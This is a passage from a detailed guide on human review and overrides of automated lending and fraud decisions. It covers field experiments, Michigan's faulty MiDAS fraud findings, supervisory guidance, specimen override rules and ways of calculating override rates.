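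The explanation may have helped evaluators find what mattered in a long file, while the file let them check the explanation. An evaluator who sees only the explanation has little means of testing it. The benefit also depends on having time to read the file. A reviewer with two minutes per case may get no more from a long file than from a short one.

Instructions can also affect how carefully people check. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment by Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Telling officers to disagree more often would be a worse instruction, because it would encourage overrides even when there was no reason for them.

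The trade creditors' slider encouraged a similar habit. It started at the model's recommendation, and lenders were asked to move it only when they knew something about the customer. If the screen had shown an empty box, they might have relied more on their general impressions. The experiment didn't test other designs, so the size of the starting point's effect is unknown.

### Fraud analysts and explanations

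Explanations have been less useful in fraud control. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), by Jesus and colleagues, tested three professional fraud analysts on real transactions. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's fraud score, or the data with the score and an explanation of it. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, common methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to the score.

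The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate. Adding explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that fraud teams should show explanations if they show scores.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test, again with three professional analysts and the same three methods, but made the task more like the analysts' real work. This time they found no evidence that explanations improved on the score alone, and the explanations made analysts slower.

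The design mattered partly because half the transactions in the first study were fraudulent, far more than an analyst would normally see. Suppose one method catches 90% of frauds and declines 20% of honest payments, while another catches 75% and declines 5%. In a sample that is half fraud, both are 85% accurate. If only 10% of payments are fraudulent, the first is 81% accurate and the second is 93% accurate.

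Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, whatever it costs. Suppose each missed fraud costs $200 and each wrongly declined payment costs $10. In 1,000 payments that include 100 frauds, the first way of working costs $3,800 and the second $5,450, even though the first is 12 points less accurate. The second study therefore also measured how much money analysts' decisions gained or lost.

Its result is the better guide for a fraud team because its conditions were closer to those of the job. But both studies tested only three analysts, so even thousands of decisions would be weak evidence of how other analysts would respond. Explanations may also have uses that neither study measured, such as training new analysts or helping staff answer customers' complaints.

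### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 or 14 days received a finding of fraud. The program couldn't judge intent, so anyone who chose certain multiple-choice answers received the same finding, even if she also said that she hadn't meant to mislead the agency.

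A claimant then owed the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming in 2013, didn't answer a questionnaire that appeared in her online account in May 2014. A year later the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes wrongly accused people who lost wages, homes and cars or went bankrupt. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

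An early state review of some cases found that the system was wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final figures appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover 62,784 fraud findings that people hadn't appealed:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
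|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases that investigators handled had about half the error rate of cases the computer decided alone, but the investigators may not account for all of that difference. Nobody assigned the cases at random, and the evidence in the computer's cases may have been weaker from the start. Someone who never answered the questionnaire could receive a finding overnight without anyone reading her file. If the cases that reached an investigator more often included replies or records from an employer, their error rate would have been lower even if the investigators had added nothing.

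The figures could also understate what investigators achieved, because they include only cases that ended in a finding of fraud. Suppose 100 cases reached investigators, and 85 of the people were innocent. If the investigators cleared 73 of those 85 and upheld the other cases, 12 of the remaining 27 findings would be wrong. The error rate would be 44%, the same as in the table, even though the investigators had prevented most of the wrongful findings. The review's figures fit both this possibility and one in which the investigators cleared nobody.

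Involving a person was a poor safeguard, since about 9,900 findings that had gone to an investigator were still wrong. According to the court, staff could make fraud findings using the same *logic trees*, or sequences of fixed rules, as the computer. An investigator who must treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud can't correct that rule by reading the file more carefully.

A rule that averaged wages over a whole quarter led to 72% of the reversals in partly human cases, according to the agency's interim review, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging would make it look as if she earned about $462 every week, including those when she had no work. An investigator could have found the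 mistake by asking the employer for weekly figures, although the agency said employers were often reluctant to supply them.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing data left the system without information it needed. An investigator who relied on the same incomplete record would probably have made the same error.

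Even the split between automatic and human decisions is uncertain. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log marked the steps as automatic, and they had taken place seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In most of the reversals, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so the 85% is an error rate for fraud accusations, not for findings of overpayment.

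### What the wider research found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), which is conventionally considered small.

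AI can improve people's work even when the two together do worse than the AI alone. If reviewers are right 70% of the time alone, a model 90% and the two together 85%, the model has helped the reviewers, but the firm would do better using the model alone. Combining the two typically led to losses when the AI alone was better than people, and to gains when people were better than the AI. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something.

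Lending and fraud screening are decision tasks, and models are usually better than people at ranking large numbers of similar cases. The average is therefore a good reason for caution if a firm plans to have reviewers recheck every result. It is less relevant if reviewers get a few chosen cases and the means to find out more. The trade credit experiment shows that reviewers can improve results even when the model is good overall, because they needed to be better than the model for only one group of borrowers.

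### When discretion has paid

Discretion has worked best when reviewers had relevant information that the model lacked. It helped trade creditors assess obscure customers, and it helped Chinese loan officers when they learned about a business's prospects or family support. Results were poor when reviewers reworked the data the model already used, as the car lender's underwriters probably did.

Reviewers may use their knowledge badly if they gain from doing so. A lender that pays underwriters for the number of loans they make should expect them to find reasons to approve. It can reduce the problem by judging them partly on how their loans perform, or by limiting how much they can lend, though neither will help if underwriters don't have time to look into a case. The microloan experiment suggests that they also need the full file and a reason to question the model's result.

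A firm should therefore start by allowing overrides for the kinds of cases in which its own reviewers have shown an advantage. It can run a small version of the slider experiment by letting a random half of its reviewers adjust the model's result for, say, applicants with thin credit files, and comparing profits between the two groups. It should compare all applicants assigned to each group, including those whose results nobody changed, because overridden cases alone would show how the reviewers' choices turned out but not what would have happened without their discretion.

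### The rare case

Experiments of this kind may miss the rare case in which a reviewer prevents a very large loss. If reviewers prevent one loss of $2 million in every 50,000 files, they save an average of $40 a file, which more than covers the cost of a $30 review. But a trial with 10,000 reviewed files would have about an 82% chance of containing no such case, and the lender might then conclude that reviews lose money.

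The car lender's experiment had about a million applications in each group, enough to include events that rare. But a car lender can't lose $2 million on one borrower, so the result is weak evidence about large business loans. Profit per loan also leaves out the harm to a customer who loses her home after a false accusation.

A model may also fail when conditions change suddenly. *When Models Fail* points out that lenders vary widely in how much they automate, despite evidence that automated underwriting performs better. To help explain this variation, it studies how automated underwriting of car loans held up during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the data behind the models became less reliable. A lender that has dismissed all its underwriters can't quickly return to manual decisions if its model stops working.

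These are good reasons to keep people involved, but weaker reasons to give every reviewer discretion over every file. If ordinary mistakes from that discretion cost $60 a file, preventing the $2 million loss costs $3 million. The lender could instead let reviewers stop a case when they see specific signs of serious harm, such as a forged document or a payment that would empty a customer's savings. Random audits and a manual process for emergencies would cover some of the remaining risk.

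The Michigan disaster was a fault repeated across tens of thousands of cases, many of which people had handled. An investigator looking at one file could suspect that a claimant who hadn't answered a questionnaire was hiding something. The fault would have been easier to see if someone had counted the people who hadn't answered and called a random sample of them to ask why.

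## Writing the override rule and controlling changes

A firm that lets reviewers override the system's decisions needs a rule that states who may do so, in which direction, up to what amount, on what evidence and with whose approval, and what they must record. The firm also has to control changes to the cut-off score, because moving it by a few points can change more decisions than all the reviewers' overrides combined.

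### Three types of override

American bank examiners divide overrides into informational, policy and intuitive types. In its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the OCC told banks to track the volume of each type and measure how the resulting loans performed.

An informational override rests on a fact that is missing from the model's data or too rare there for the model to use. The OCC mentions applicants who keep large deposits at the bank or have enough collateral. The evidence is strongest for these overrides, since the trade creditors' advantage probably came from information the model lacked. A lender should allow them when the reviewer can produce a document, but only down to a fixed score. The evidence needed doubles for every 20 points below the example lender's cut-off of 565, so the new fact must be at least twice as common among good borrowers as among defaulters at 545, and four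 times as common at 525. Approving someone without such a fact loses the lender an average of $491 at 545 and $1,246 at 525.

If the credit file contains a mistake, staff should correct it and score the applicant again. She may then pass without an override. The system should keep both scores, because a salesperson who changes an income from $45,000 to $60,000 just so the application passes has in effect made a low-side override that no count of overrides will include.

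A policy override follows a special rule for a certain kind of application, such as approving people who have been customers for ten years if they score at least 555. Reviewers can apply such a rule consistently, and managers can test it. But if everyone who meets the condition gets the same answer, the system should apply the rule automatically to save reviewers' time. A lender should therefore treat a manual policy override as a trial with an end date, then either program the rule into the system or drop it.

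An intuitive override rests on what the OCC calls "gut feeling". An experienced underwriter may sense that something is wrong with a file before she can say what it is. But nobody else can check her reason, and the firm can't teach it to new staff or add it to the model. Hunches also make it easy to treat similar applicants differently. A sensible compromise is to let a hunch justify an inquiry, such as a call to the employer, but not a decision. The override becomes informational if the inquiry turns something up, and otherwise the system's result stands.

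A lender that thinks its underwriters' hunches are better than this can test them. Hunches to refuse are easy to test, because the underwriter can record the hunch and the lender can approve the loan anyway. Suppose underwriters would have refused 200 applicants above the cut-off, and 24 of them (12%) later default, compared with 4% of other borrowers with the same scores. The hunches clearly help predict default, but the 95% confidence interval for the flagged group's default rate runs from about 8% to 17%. That range includes the break-even rate of 10%, so the lender still can't tell whether refusing such applicants would save money. To test hunches to approve, the lender could approve a random half of the applicants below the cut-off whom underwriters favour, up to a fixed number.

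### Limits on the number of overrides

The OCC told banks to write a policy on maximum override rates, whether they built their model or bought it. It gave no figure, but said a reasonable level depends on the product, on whether the model is used to make the decision or only to inform it, and on how far the bank has moved from manual to automated lending.

A strict cap on overrides can produce arbitrary results. If 2,000 applicants a month score below the cut-off and the lender caps approvals among them at 3%, its reviewers can approve 60. After that, they must refuse an applicant whose documents would have got her the loan a week earlier. Early in the month, they may see the 60 as a quota to fill. For informational overrides, the 3% works better as a trigger, so that exceeding it starts a review of the files but doesn't stop the overrides.

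Strict caps suit intuitive overrides and trial policies, where the lender doesn't yet know whether the approvals make money. Sixty unsupported approvals at a score of 545 would cost about $29,500, which a lender might accept in order to find out.

The FDIC's credit card manual warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". It also treats a lack of exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign, because the policy may be too general to set clear limits. For example, if underwriters may approve any "creditworthy" applicant, no approval would count as an exception.

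### How mistakes differ by direction

The rule should not treat all departures alike, because the mistakes fall on different people and some are much easier to see than others.

| Reviewer's decision | Harm if she is wrong | What the firm later sees |
|---|---|---|
| Approve below the cut-off | The lender loses money and the borrower has a debt she can't repay | A default, usually many months later |
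| Refuse above the cut-off | A good applicant goes without the loan and the lender loses the profit | Nothing, unless she complains |
| Release an alert | Someone loses the stolen money | A fraud report, often within weeks |
| Uphold a block | An honest customer can't pay | Nothing, unless she complains |

A reviewer who fears blame will prefer to err by refusing, because a default or fraud she let through can be traced to her, while a good borrower she turned away usually can't. Yet a baseless refusal at a score of 605 costs the lender $438 in expected profit, nearly as much as a baseless approval at 545. The lender should therefore require the same quality of evidence for overrides that refuse applicants as for overrides that approve them.

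The same goes for fraud. Upholding a block isn't an override, but the rule should still require the analyst to give a reason. Otherwise a busy analyst will uphold the block, because that takes one click while releasing it takes a phone call and a written note.

### Second approvals and sales incentives

A second approval is worth paying for when a mistake would be expensive. If one proposed override in five has no sound basis and a second underwriter stops half of those, a $30 check pays for itself only when an unsupported override costs the lender more than $300 on average. That is true for approvals below a score of about 552 and refusals above about 587, though the harm to the applicant is a reason to start checking refusals at a lower score. If the loan is ten times as large, the check is worthwhile for approvals within two points of the cut-off.

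This calculation leaves out sound overrides that the second underwriter blocks by mistake. It also assumes that she judges each case independently. She should read the documents before she sees her colleague's recommendation. Otherwise, she may just agree with it, as reviewers sometimes do with a model's recommendation.

Neither of them should gain from the loan. A salesperson on a $50 commission per loan earns that amount even from an unsupported approval that costs the lender $491. The model-risk guidance that the OCC (2011) issued with the Federal Reserve describes a related bias in people who use models. They tend to challenge the parts that affect their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. A salesperson may collect the evidence for an override because she knows the customer, but the decision should go to someone who earns nothing from the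 sale and doesn't report to the sales manager. The OCC's retail lending handbook similarly says that the credit administration staff who enter contract terms and credit limits into the servicing system after approval should report to managers outside loan origination.

Fraud analysts may have a target for alerts closed per hour, which rewards them for making whichever decision is quicker. A firm should therefore judge analysts partly on a sample of their decisions that someone else has rechecked.

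### Reason codes and temporary permissions

The OCC asked banks for a special report that tracks all overrides by reason. The report is useful only if the reasons are specific. If the list of reason codes includes "other", reviewers in a hurry will choose it, and the firm won't learn what the model is missing.

If "other" is deleted, a reviewer with an unusual case will pick the nearest code. A better system has a "no code fits" button that sends the file to a supervisor instead of completing the override. The supervisor writes out the reason and adds a code if the same reason keeps coming up. She should also check a few files a week against their codes to catch reviewers who always choose the first code on the list.

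Some overrides respond to a temporary event. If a large employer's payroll system fails, for example, thousands of people may miss a payment, and the lender may let reviewers disregard payments missed that month. The OCC and the FDIC also accept that overrides may rise for a time while a bank moves to a new scoring system and its staff learn to trust it. The OCC wanted banks to phase out, as soon as possible, any overrides they had not shown to be effective.

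That is hard to apply to a short permission, which will end long before anyone knows how the loans turned out. The lender should therefore limit both how long the permission lasts and how many loans it covers. If the permission ends after 90 days or 100 loans, the lender can lose at most about $49,000 if every loan is an unsupported approval at 545. The loans should keep their code after the permission ends. The FDIC has examiners check whether a bank drops or changes exception codes in a way that spoils later comparisons.

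### A specimen rule for a lender

This rule is for the example lender, which has a cut-off of 565 and a typical loan of $10,000. Another lender would need to work out its own numbers.

1. An underwriter may approve an applicant who scores between 545 and 564, for up to $10,000, or refuse an applicant who scores 565 or more. Nobody may approve an applicant below 545.
2. The underwriter must rely on a fact that the score does not include, and must attach a document that proves it. If the fact shows that the data were wrong, she must correct them and score the applicant again.
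3. A second underwriter must agree to any approval below 552 and any refusal at 587 or above. She reads the documents before she sees the first underwriter's recommendation.
4. Neither underwriter may earn commission on the loan or report to a sales manager.
5. The underwriter chooses one reason code. If no code fits, she sends the file to her supervisor.
6. The system records both scores if there are two, the model version, the cut-off that day, the system's result, the final decision, the code, the names of both underwriters and the time.
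7. If approvals below the cut-off exceed 3% of the month's applicants below it, the head of credit risk reviews the files within five working days. Overrides continue in the meantime.
8. A temporary permission ends after 90 days or 100 loans, whichever comes first. The head of credit risk may renew it once.

Clause 1 will sometimes produce a bad result, such as refusing an applicant who scores 540 but has just inherited a house. The lender could let senior staff make exceptions in such cases, but these would need their own cap, since reviewers would refer their hardest cases to senior staff. The record of the cut-off in clause 6 is easy to forget. If the cut-off moves from 565 to 555 in March, an approval at 560 is an override in February but automatic in April, and nobody can tell which it was from the score alone.

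### A specimen rule for a fraud team

1. An analyst may release a held transfer or unlock a card when the payment is up to $1,000. A senior analyst may do so up to $10,000, and the fraud manager above that.
2. Before a release, the analyst must speak to the customer on a number that the customer registered at least 30 days ago. She must ask how the payment came about and who suggested it.
3. Before upholding a block, the analyst must record a specific ground, such as another victim's report about the recipient. The fraud score is not a sufficient ground.
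4. If the customer doesn't answer, the case stays open until the end of the permitted hold. The analyst then sends it to a senior analyst and records the outcome as unknown.
5. If someone else appears to control the account, nobody may release a payment from it until the customer has proved her identity again.
6. A release applies to one payment. Only a senior analyst may exempt a recipient from future alerts, and the exemption ends after 30 days.
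7. The system records the score, the threshold, the decision, the ground, the analyst's name, and when she opened and closed the case.

Clause 2 specifies 30 days because a thief who takes over an account may change the phone number first. The questions in that clause address authorised scams. Clause 6 covers marking a recipient as safe, a permission that is easy to grant and forget. If an analyst grants it after one honest payment, a thief may be able to exploit it for years.

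A payment limit can also be too low. If most held payments exceed a $1,000 limit, the senior analysts will fall behind and honest customers will wait longer. Before adopting its limits, the team should check them against the amounts in last month's alerts.

### Changing the cut-off

A lender that finds too many overrides for scores between 555 and 564 can reduce its override count by lowering its cut-off to 555. It still makes those loans, and it now also accepts all the other applicants in that range. The FDIC tells examiners that when a bank has revised its policies in response to many exceptions, they should assess how the revision affects the bank's risk.

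A change to the cut-off needs at least as much control as an override. According to the OCC's handbook, managers at the appropriate level should approve the criteria for automatic approvals and manual reviews, and a clear audit trail should document the process. One of the handbook's questions is whether each model has an owner who is accountable for its use and performance. The cut-off should have an owner too, preferably a credit or fraud manager who answers for both losses and wrongful refusals, because an owner who answers only for losses will keep tightening it.

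The owner should put the case for a change in writing, with a forecast. Suppose she wants to move the cut-off from 565 to 555 because a test of 400 loans at 555 produced 32 defaults, a rate of 8%, which is below the break-even rate of 10%. Someone independent should try to find fault with the proposal. He might point out that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 11%, so the loans could still lose money, and suggest a larger test or a limit on the number of new loans. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this *effective challenge* and says that the challengers need expertise, independence, and enough standing to bring about a change. A junior analyst who reports to the owner lacks the independence and standing to do this.

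Once a new threshold is approved, a different person should enter it in the system. The FDIC warns that improper changes to a model can be used to dodge risk limits or disguise losses, and says that only approved parties should be able to alter the model's code.

The firm also needs a dated log. In 1997 the OCC recommended a "portfolio chronology log", a record of events that affect lending, and observed that many banks didn't use one. Suppose defaults rise among loans made in March. If the log shows that the lender lowered its cut-off on 3 March and began a mailing campaign on 10 March, its analysts can test both explanations before they conclude that the model is at fault. Each entry should give the old and new cut-offs, the customers affected, the forecast, and the names of the people who proposed, challenged and approved the change.

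The log should also record changes that don't affect the cut-off. The FDIC points out that a bank can take on more risk without changing its minimum score, by raising credit limits or sending more of its offers to people with lower scores.

### Rollback and emergency tightening

A fraud team can stop the extra blocks at once by restoring its old threshold, but a lender that restores its old cut-off still has the loans it made in the meantime. The lender can't wait for defaults to reveal a bad change, so it needs an earlier signal, such as the number of approvals. If past applications suggest that lowering the cut-off from 565 to 555 will add 300 approvals a month, and the first month adds 900, the owner should restore the old cut-off and look for the cause. It might be a coding mistake, or brokers who have learned about the change and are sending weaker applicants. The firm should write down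 the signal and the limit before the change takes effect, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the result.

In an emergency there is no time for a full review, so the duty manager should be able to tighten the blocking threshold alone. The old threshold should return after 24 hours unless its owner renews the change. Suppose the duty manager lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 during a fraud attack, and this blocks 3,000 more honest payments a day at a cost of $10 each. The change is worthwhile only while it prevents more than $30,000 of fraud a day. Without an expiry, the cost would continue after the attack ends, and nobody is likely to notice. The system should warn the owner a few hours before the change expires, in case the attack is still under way. Nobody should be able to use this emergency power to loosen a threshold.

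A lender has more time but less information. Suppose 1,000 applicants a month score between 565 and 584, with an average of about 575, and the lender fears that their odds of repayment have halved. Raising the cut-off from 565 to 585 would lose about $163 in profit per applicant if the odds have not changed, while leaving it at 565 would lose about $215 per applicant if they have halved. The lender should raise the cut-off if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that the odds have halved, and should set a date to review the decision.

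The OCC accepted that a bank might do nothing if it had enough evidence that a change in borrowers' behaviour was small and likely to be brief. But it warned that if the change turned out to be permanent, a bank that waited would keep making poorer loans. Replacing the model is too slow for an emergency, since developing and validating a new one may take 12 to 24 months.

### When a vendor supplies the model or the cut-off

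Many firms buy their model from a vendor, which sometimes recommends a cut-off as well. That cut-off is only a starting point, because the break-even calculation depends on the lender's own gains and losses, which the vendor doesn't know. According to the OCC, the manual supplied with a scoring model also sets out a reasonable level of overrides. That figure may be useful as a comparison, but it is weak evidence of whether the lender's reviewers are right.

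A vendor can also change the meaning of a cut-off without moving it. Suppose a new version of the model scores everyone 12 points higher. Someone who now scores 565 would have scored 553 before, so her chance of default is about 14% and the lender loses $265 on average by approving her. The contract should require notice of every new version and let the lender run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

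Vendors sometimes won't share their formulas. The FDIC tells examiners to look closely at banks that rely on a vendor's general acceptance in the industry without doing their own review. A bank that can't inspect the model can still compare its scores with what the bank's own customers later did. If a fraud vendor returns only "accept" or "decline", the firm should also ask for the score, which it needs to set a referral band or test another threshold.

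### What supervisors expect

American supervisors had an explicit position on overrides for almost three decades. The 1997 bulletin warned that too many overrides defeat the purpose of a scoring model, and it called for clear guidelines on who may override a score and when. The OCC's 2011 guidance attributed more of the problem to the model, saying that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". Banks were expected to evaluate the reasons for overrides and analyse how the overrides performed.

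On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 bulletin. The new guidance calls for monitoring, documentation and effective challenge in general terms but never mentions overrides. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't set enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's version adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

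The new guidance leaves some doubt about whether it covers cut-offs. It excludes fixed, rule-based processes that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. A credit score is clearly a model under this definition. A rule that refuses everyone who scores below 565 might not be, although a lender that derived the 565 from a break-even calculation has used economic theory. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language-model agent that closes fraud alerts. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on the subject.

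Nothing in the 2026 guidance suggests that the old advice on overrides was wrong. A bank that stops tracking overrides saves a little work but loses one of its few sources of evidence about applicants below the cut-off. The change matters more inside the bank, because a risk manager who wants to limit overrides can no longer tell the sales department that the OCC expects a limit.

The FDIC's 2007 card manual and the OCC's 2021 retail lending handbook still give detailed advice. The April announcements did not withdraw either one, though the handbook refers readers to the 2011 guidance, which no longer applies. In June the OCC combined several lending documents into a new booklet, announced in its *Credit Risk* (2026). A bank that relies on the 2021 handbook should ask the OCC whether it is still in effect.

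Rules elsewhere are more specific. Under the Basel framework, banks that use their own models to calculate capital must identify who may approve an override and track the overridden cases separately. They must also monitor cases in which someone altered the model's inputs, which would catch the salesperson who changed an applicant's income. The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation also requires the bank to analyse the results of each person who makes overrides. These rules concern the risk grades used to calculate capital, so they don't apply to an online lender that has no approved capital model.

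The European Banking Authority's guidelines on loan origination, in force since June 2021, apply more directly to everyday lending. Under these guidelines, banks that automate credit decisions should have procedures for overrides and escalation within their normal decision process. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles took effect in May 2024 for banks with approved capital models, and they cover adjustments that staff make to a model's output. Canada's banking supervisor published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It applies to federally regulated financial institutions of every size, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods.

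## Counting overrides

An override rate means little unless its denominator is stated. The specimen rule for lenders calls for a review when a lender approves more than 3% of the month's applicants below the cut-off. If the lender divided those approvals by all its approvals instead, it would get a different percentage, and a 3% limit would allow a different number of overrides.

### The standard rates

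The 1997 bulletin that the OCC has since withdrawn observed that vendors mostly agreed on which decisions were overrides but calculated the rates in different ways. For judging whether a scorecard is reliable, it recommended these two:

High-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off / all applicants above it

Low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off / all applicants below it

The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* uses the same definitions and adds an overall rate, which is all overrides divided by all applicants.

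Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in a month and sends those in a referral band to reviewers without a recommendation.

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the band | 6,000 | 5,880 | 120 |
| In the band | 1,500 | 600 | 900 |
| Below the band | 2,500 | 50 | 2,450 |

The high-side rate is 120 / 6,000, or 2%. The low-side rate depends on how the lender treats the band:

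| Method | Calculation | Low-side rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the band out | 50 / 2,500 | 2% |
| Count everyone below the band's upper edge, as the OCC recommended | 650 / 4,000 | 16.25% |
| Take the same 650 as a share of all approvals | 650 / 6,530 | About 10% |

The OCC's method gives an overall rate of 770 / 10,000, or 7.7%. Excluding the band, the rate is 170 out of the 8,500 applicants who received an automatic result, or 2%.

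The share of approvals is useful for forecasting losses, because it shows how much of the new lending went to people who scored below the threshold, but it is a poor measure of reviewers' behaviour. If an advertising campaign brought in another 4,000 strong applicants and the lender approved 98% of them, the share would fall from 10% to about 6%, even if reviewers treated weak applicants as before.

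### Whether to count the referral band

The OCC gave the example of a bank that sent applications scoring from 190 to 210 to an analyst and left them out of its override figures. The OCC called the exclusion inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides against the top of the band, 210. It wanted evidence of how well the scorecard assessed marginal applicants, most of whom are in the band.

In *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides*, an article for the Boston Fed, the economist Stanley Longhofer described mortgage models as sorting applications into Yes, No and Maybe. He argued that an underwriter who decides a Maybe can't be overriding the model, because the model made no decision. He accepted the term "override" for credit cards, where the score is often the only thing a lender considers.

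Longhofer's reasoning matches the strict definition of an override, but a lender that leaves the band out of its override count can improve its figures by moving the band's edges. Suppose the lender in the example lowers the bottom edge to take in another 1,000 applicants, including 45 of the 50 it approved from below the band. Its low-side rate falls from 2% to 0.3%, although no decision changes. The rate under the OCC's method stays at 16.25%.

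The OCC's method can mislead when a lender raises the top of the band. If reviewers then see 500 people the lender used to approve automatically, and approve 450 of them, the low-side rate rises to 24%. The lender appears more lenient even though it has become stricter and approves 50 fewer people.

A lender should therefore report the 2% outside the band and the 40% approval rate inside it separately, and state where the band begins and ends. It can add the 16.25% for comparison with other lenders that use the OCC's method.

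### Cases that nobody could override

Even the 2% rate has a denominator that includes applicants whom no reviewer could have approved. Under the specimen rule, for example, nobody may approve an applicant who scores below 545. If 1,500 of the 2,500 applicants below the band score too low for any exception, reviewers approved 50 of the 1,000 who were eligible, or 5%. If only 200 of those 1,000 files reached a reviewer, reviewers approved 25% of those they saw.

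The 2% is the right figure for judging how far overrides change the lender's policy, and the 25% for judging how its reviewers behave. A reviewer's override rate should include only cases that she saw and had the authority to change.

The lender should count an override when the reviewer makes the decision, not when the customer takes the loan. The FDIC defines a separate *booking rate* because some customers turn down the credit after the bank approves it. If half the people approved below the cut-off declined the loan, a count of new loans would miss half of those overrides.

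### Rates for fraud teams

Fraud teams need three figures:

Release rate = alerts released / alerts reviewed

Fraud among releases = released cases that prove fraudulent / all releases

Reversal rate = upheld blocks that the firm later reverses / all upheld blocks

The team that gets 200 alerts a day, of which 30 are real frauds, reviews 4,000 alerts in 20 working days, including 600 frauds. If its analysts uphold 90% of the alerts on frauds and mistakenly uphold 5% of the alerts on honest customers, they uphold 540 + 170 = 710 alerts and release the other 3,290, or 82%.

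An underwriting team that reversed 82% of its model's results would have little use for the model. In fraud control such a rate is normal, because most alerts are false. Even perfect analysts would release 85% of these alerts. The same analysts' release rate changes with the precision of the alerts they receive:

| Precision of alerts | Release rate |
|---|---|
| 7% | 89% |
| 15% | 82% |
| 38% | 63% |

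A fraud team that raises its alert threshold should therefore expect its release rate to fall. If a manager thought 82% was too high and set a target of 50%, analysts would have to uphold 100 alerts a day when only 30 of the day's alerts are frauds, so at least 70 honest customers a day would stay blocked.

In the example, 60 of the 3,290 releases (1.8%) prove fraudulent. If the analysts had released cases at random, the figure would have been 15%. The team should wait for late fraud reports before treating the 1.8% as final. It should also track the money lost, since one fraudulent release of $5,000 costs as much as a hundred of $50.

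The reversal rate usually understates wrongful blocks. Here 170 of the 710 upheld alerts, or 24%, involve honest customers. If only half of those customers complain and get the decision reversed, the reversal rate is 12%. Rechecking a random sample of upheld alerts gives a better estimate.

Releases of held payments and releases of blocked payments need separate lines in the count, because only releasing a blocked payment reverses a decision by the system. Alerts that expire before anyone reviews them need a third line. If the team counts them as releases, its release rate will rise whenever it is short of staff.

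### Telling a change from chance

Suppose reviewers override 10% of the cases they see, and one of them overrides 15% this month. She may have started working differently, or she may just have had more unusual files. *Control limits* show how far a rate is likely to vary by chance. If *p* is the team's rate and *n* is the reviewer's number of cases, the usual limits are three standard deviations either side:

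p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a reviewer with 200 cases, the limits are about 3.6% and 16.4%, so an override rate of 15% isn't unusual. With 40 cases, the upper limit is about 24%. The lower limit falls below zero, so even a reviewer who overrides nothing doesn't stand out.

A rate inside the limits may still reflect a real change. If a reviewer's true rate has risen from 10% to 15%, her observed rate has only about a 30% chance of crossing the upper limit in a month with 200 cases, and about a 7% chance in a month with 40.

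The formula assumes that cases are independent, which is often untrue for large totals. For a team with 10,000 cases, the limits are 9.1% and 10.9%, but one failure in an employer's payroll system could cause hundreds of overrides at once. For totals this large, the lender should base its limits on how much the rate has varied from month to month.

Comparing reviewers with the team's current average misses changes that affect the whole team. If everyone's override rate rises from 10% to 14%, no reviewer stands out. The lender should also compare the team's current rate with its past rates.

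### Allowing for different cases

Reviewers who handle harder files usually override more often. Suppose the team overrides 16% of cases near the cut-off and 4% of the rest, and its cases are split evenly between the two types, for an average of 10%. One reviewer has 160 cases near the cut-off and 40 others, and overrides 34 of the 200. Her rate of 17% is above the ordinary limit of 16.4%.

At the team's rates, a reviewer with her cases would be expected to make

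160 × 16% + 40 × 4% = 27.2 overrides

The standard deviation is √(160 × 0.16 × 0.84 + 40 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 4.8. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected 27.2 overrides, or 41.6, so her 34 overrides are well within it.

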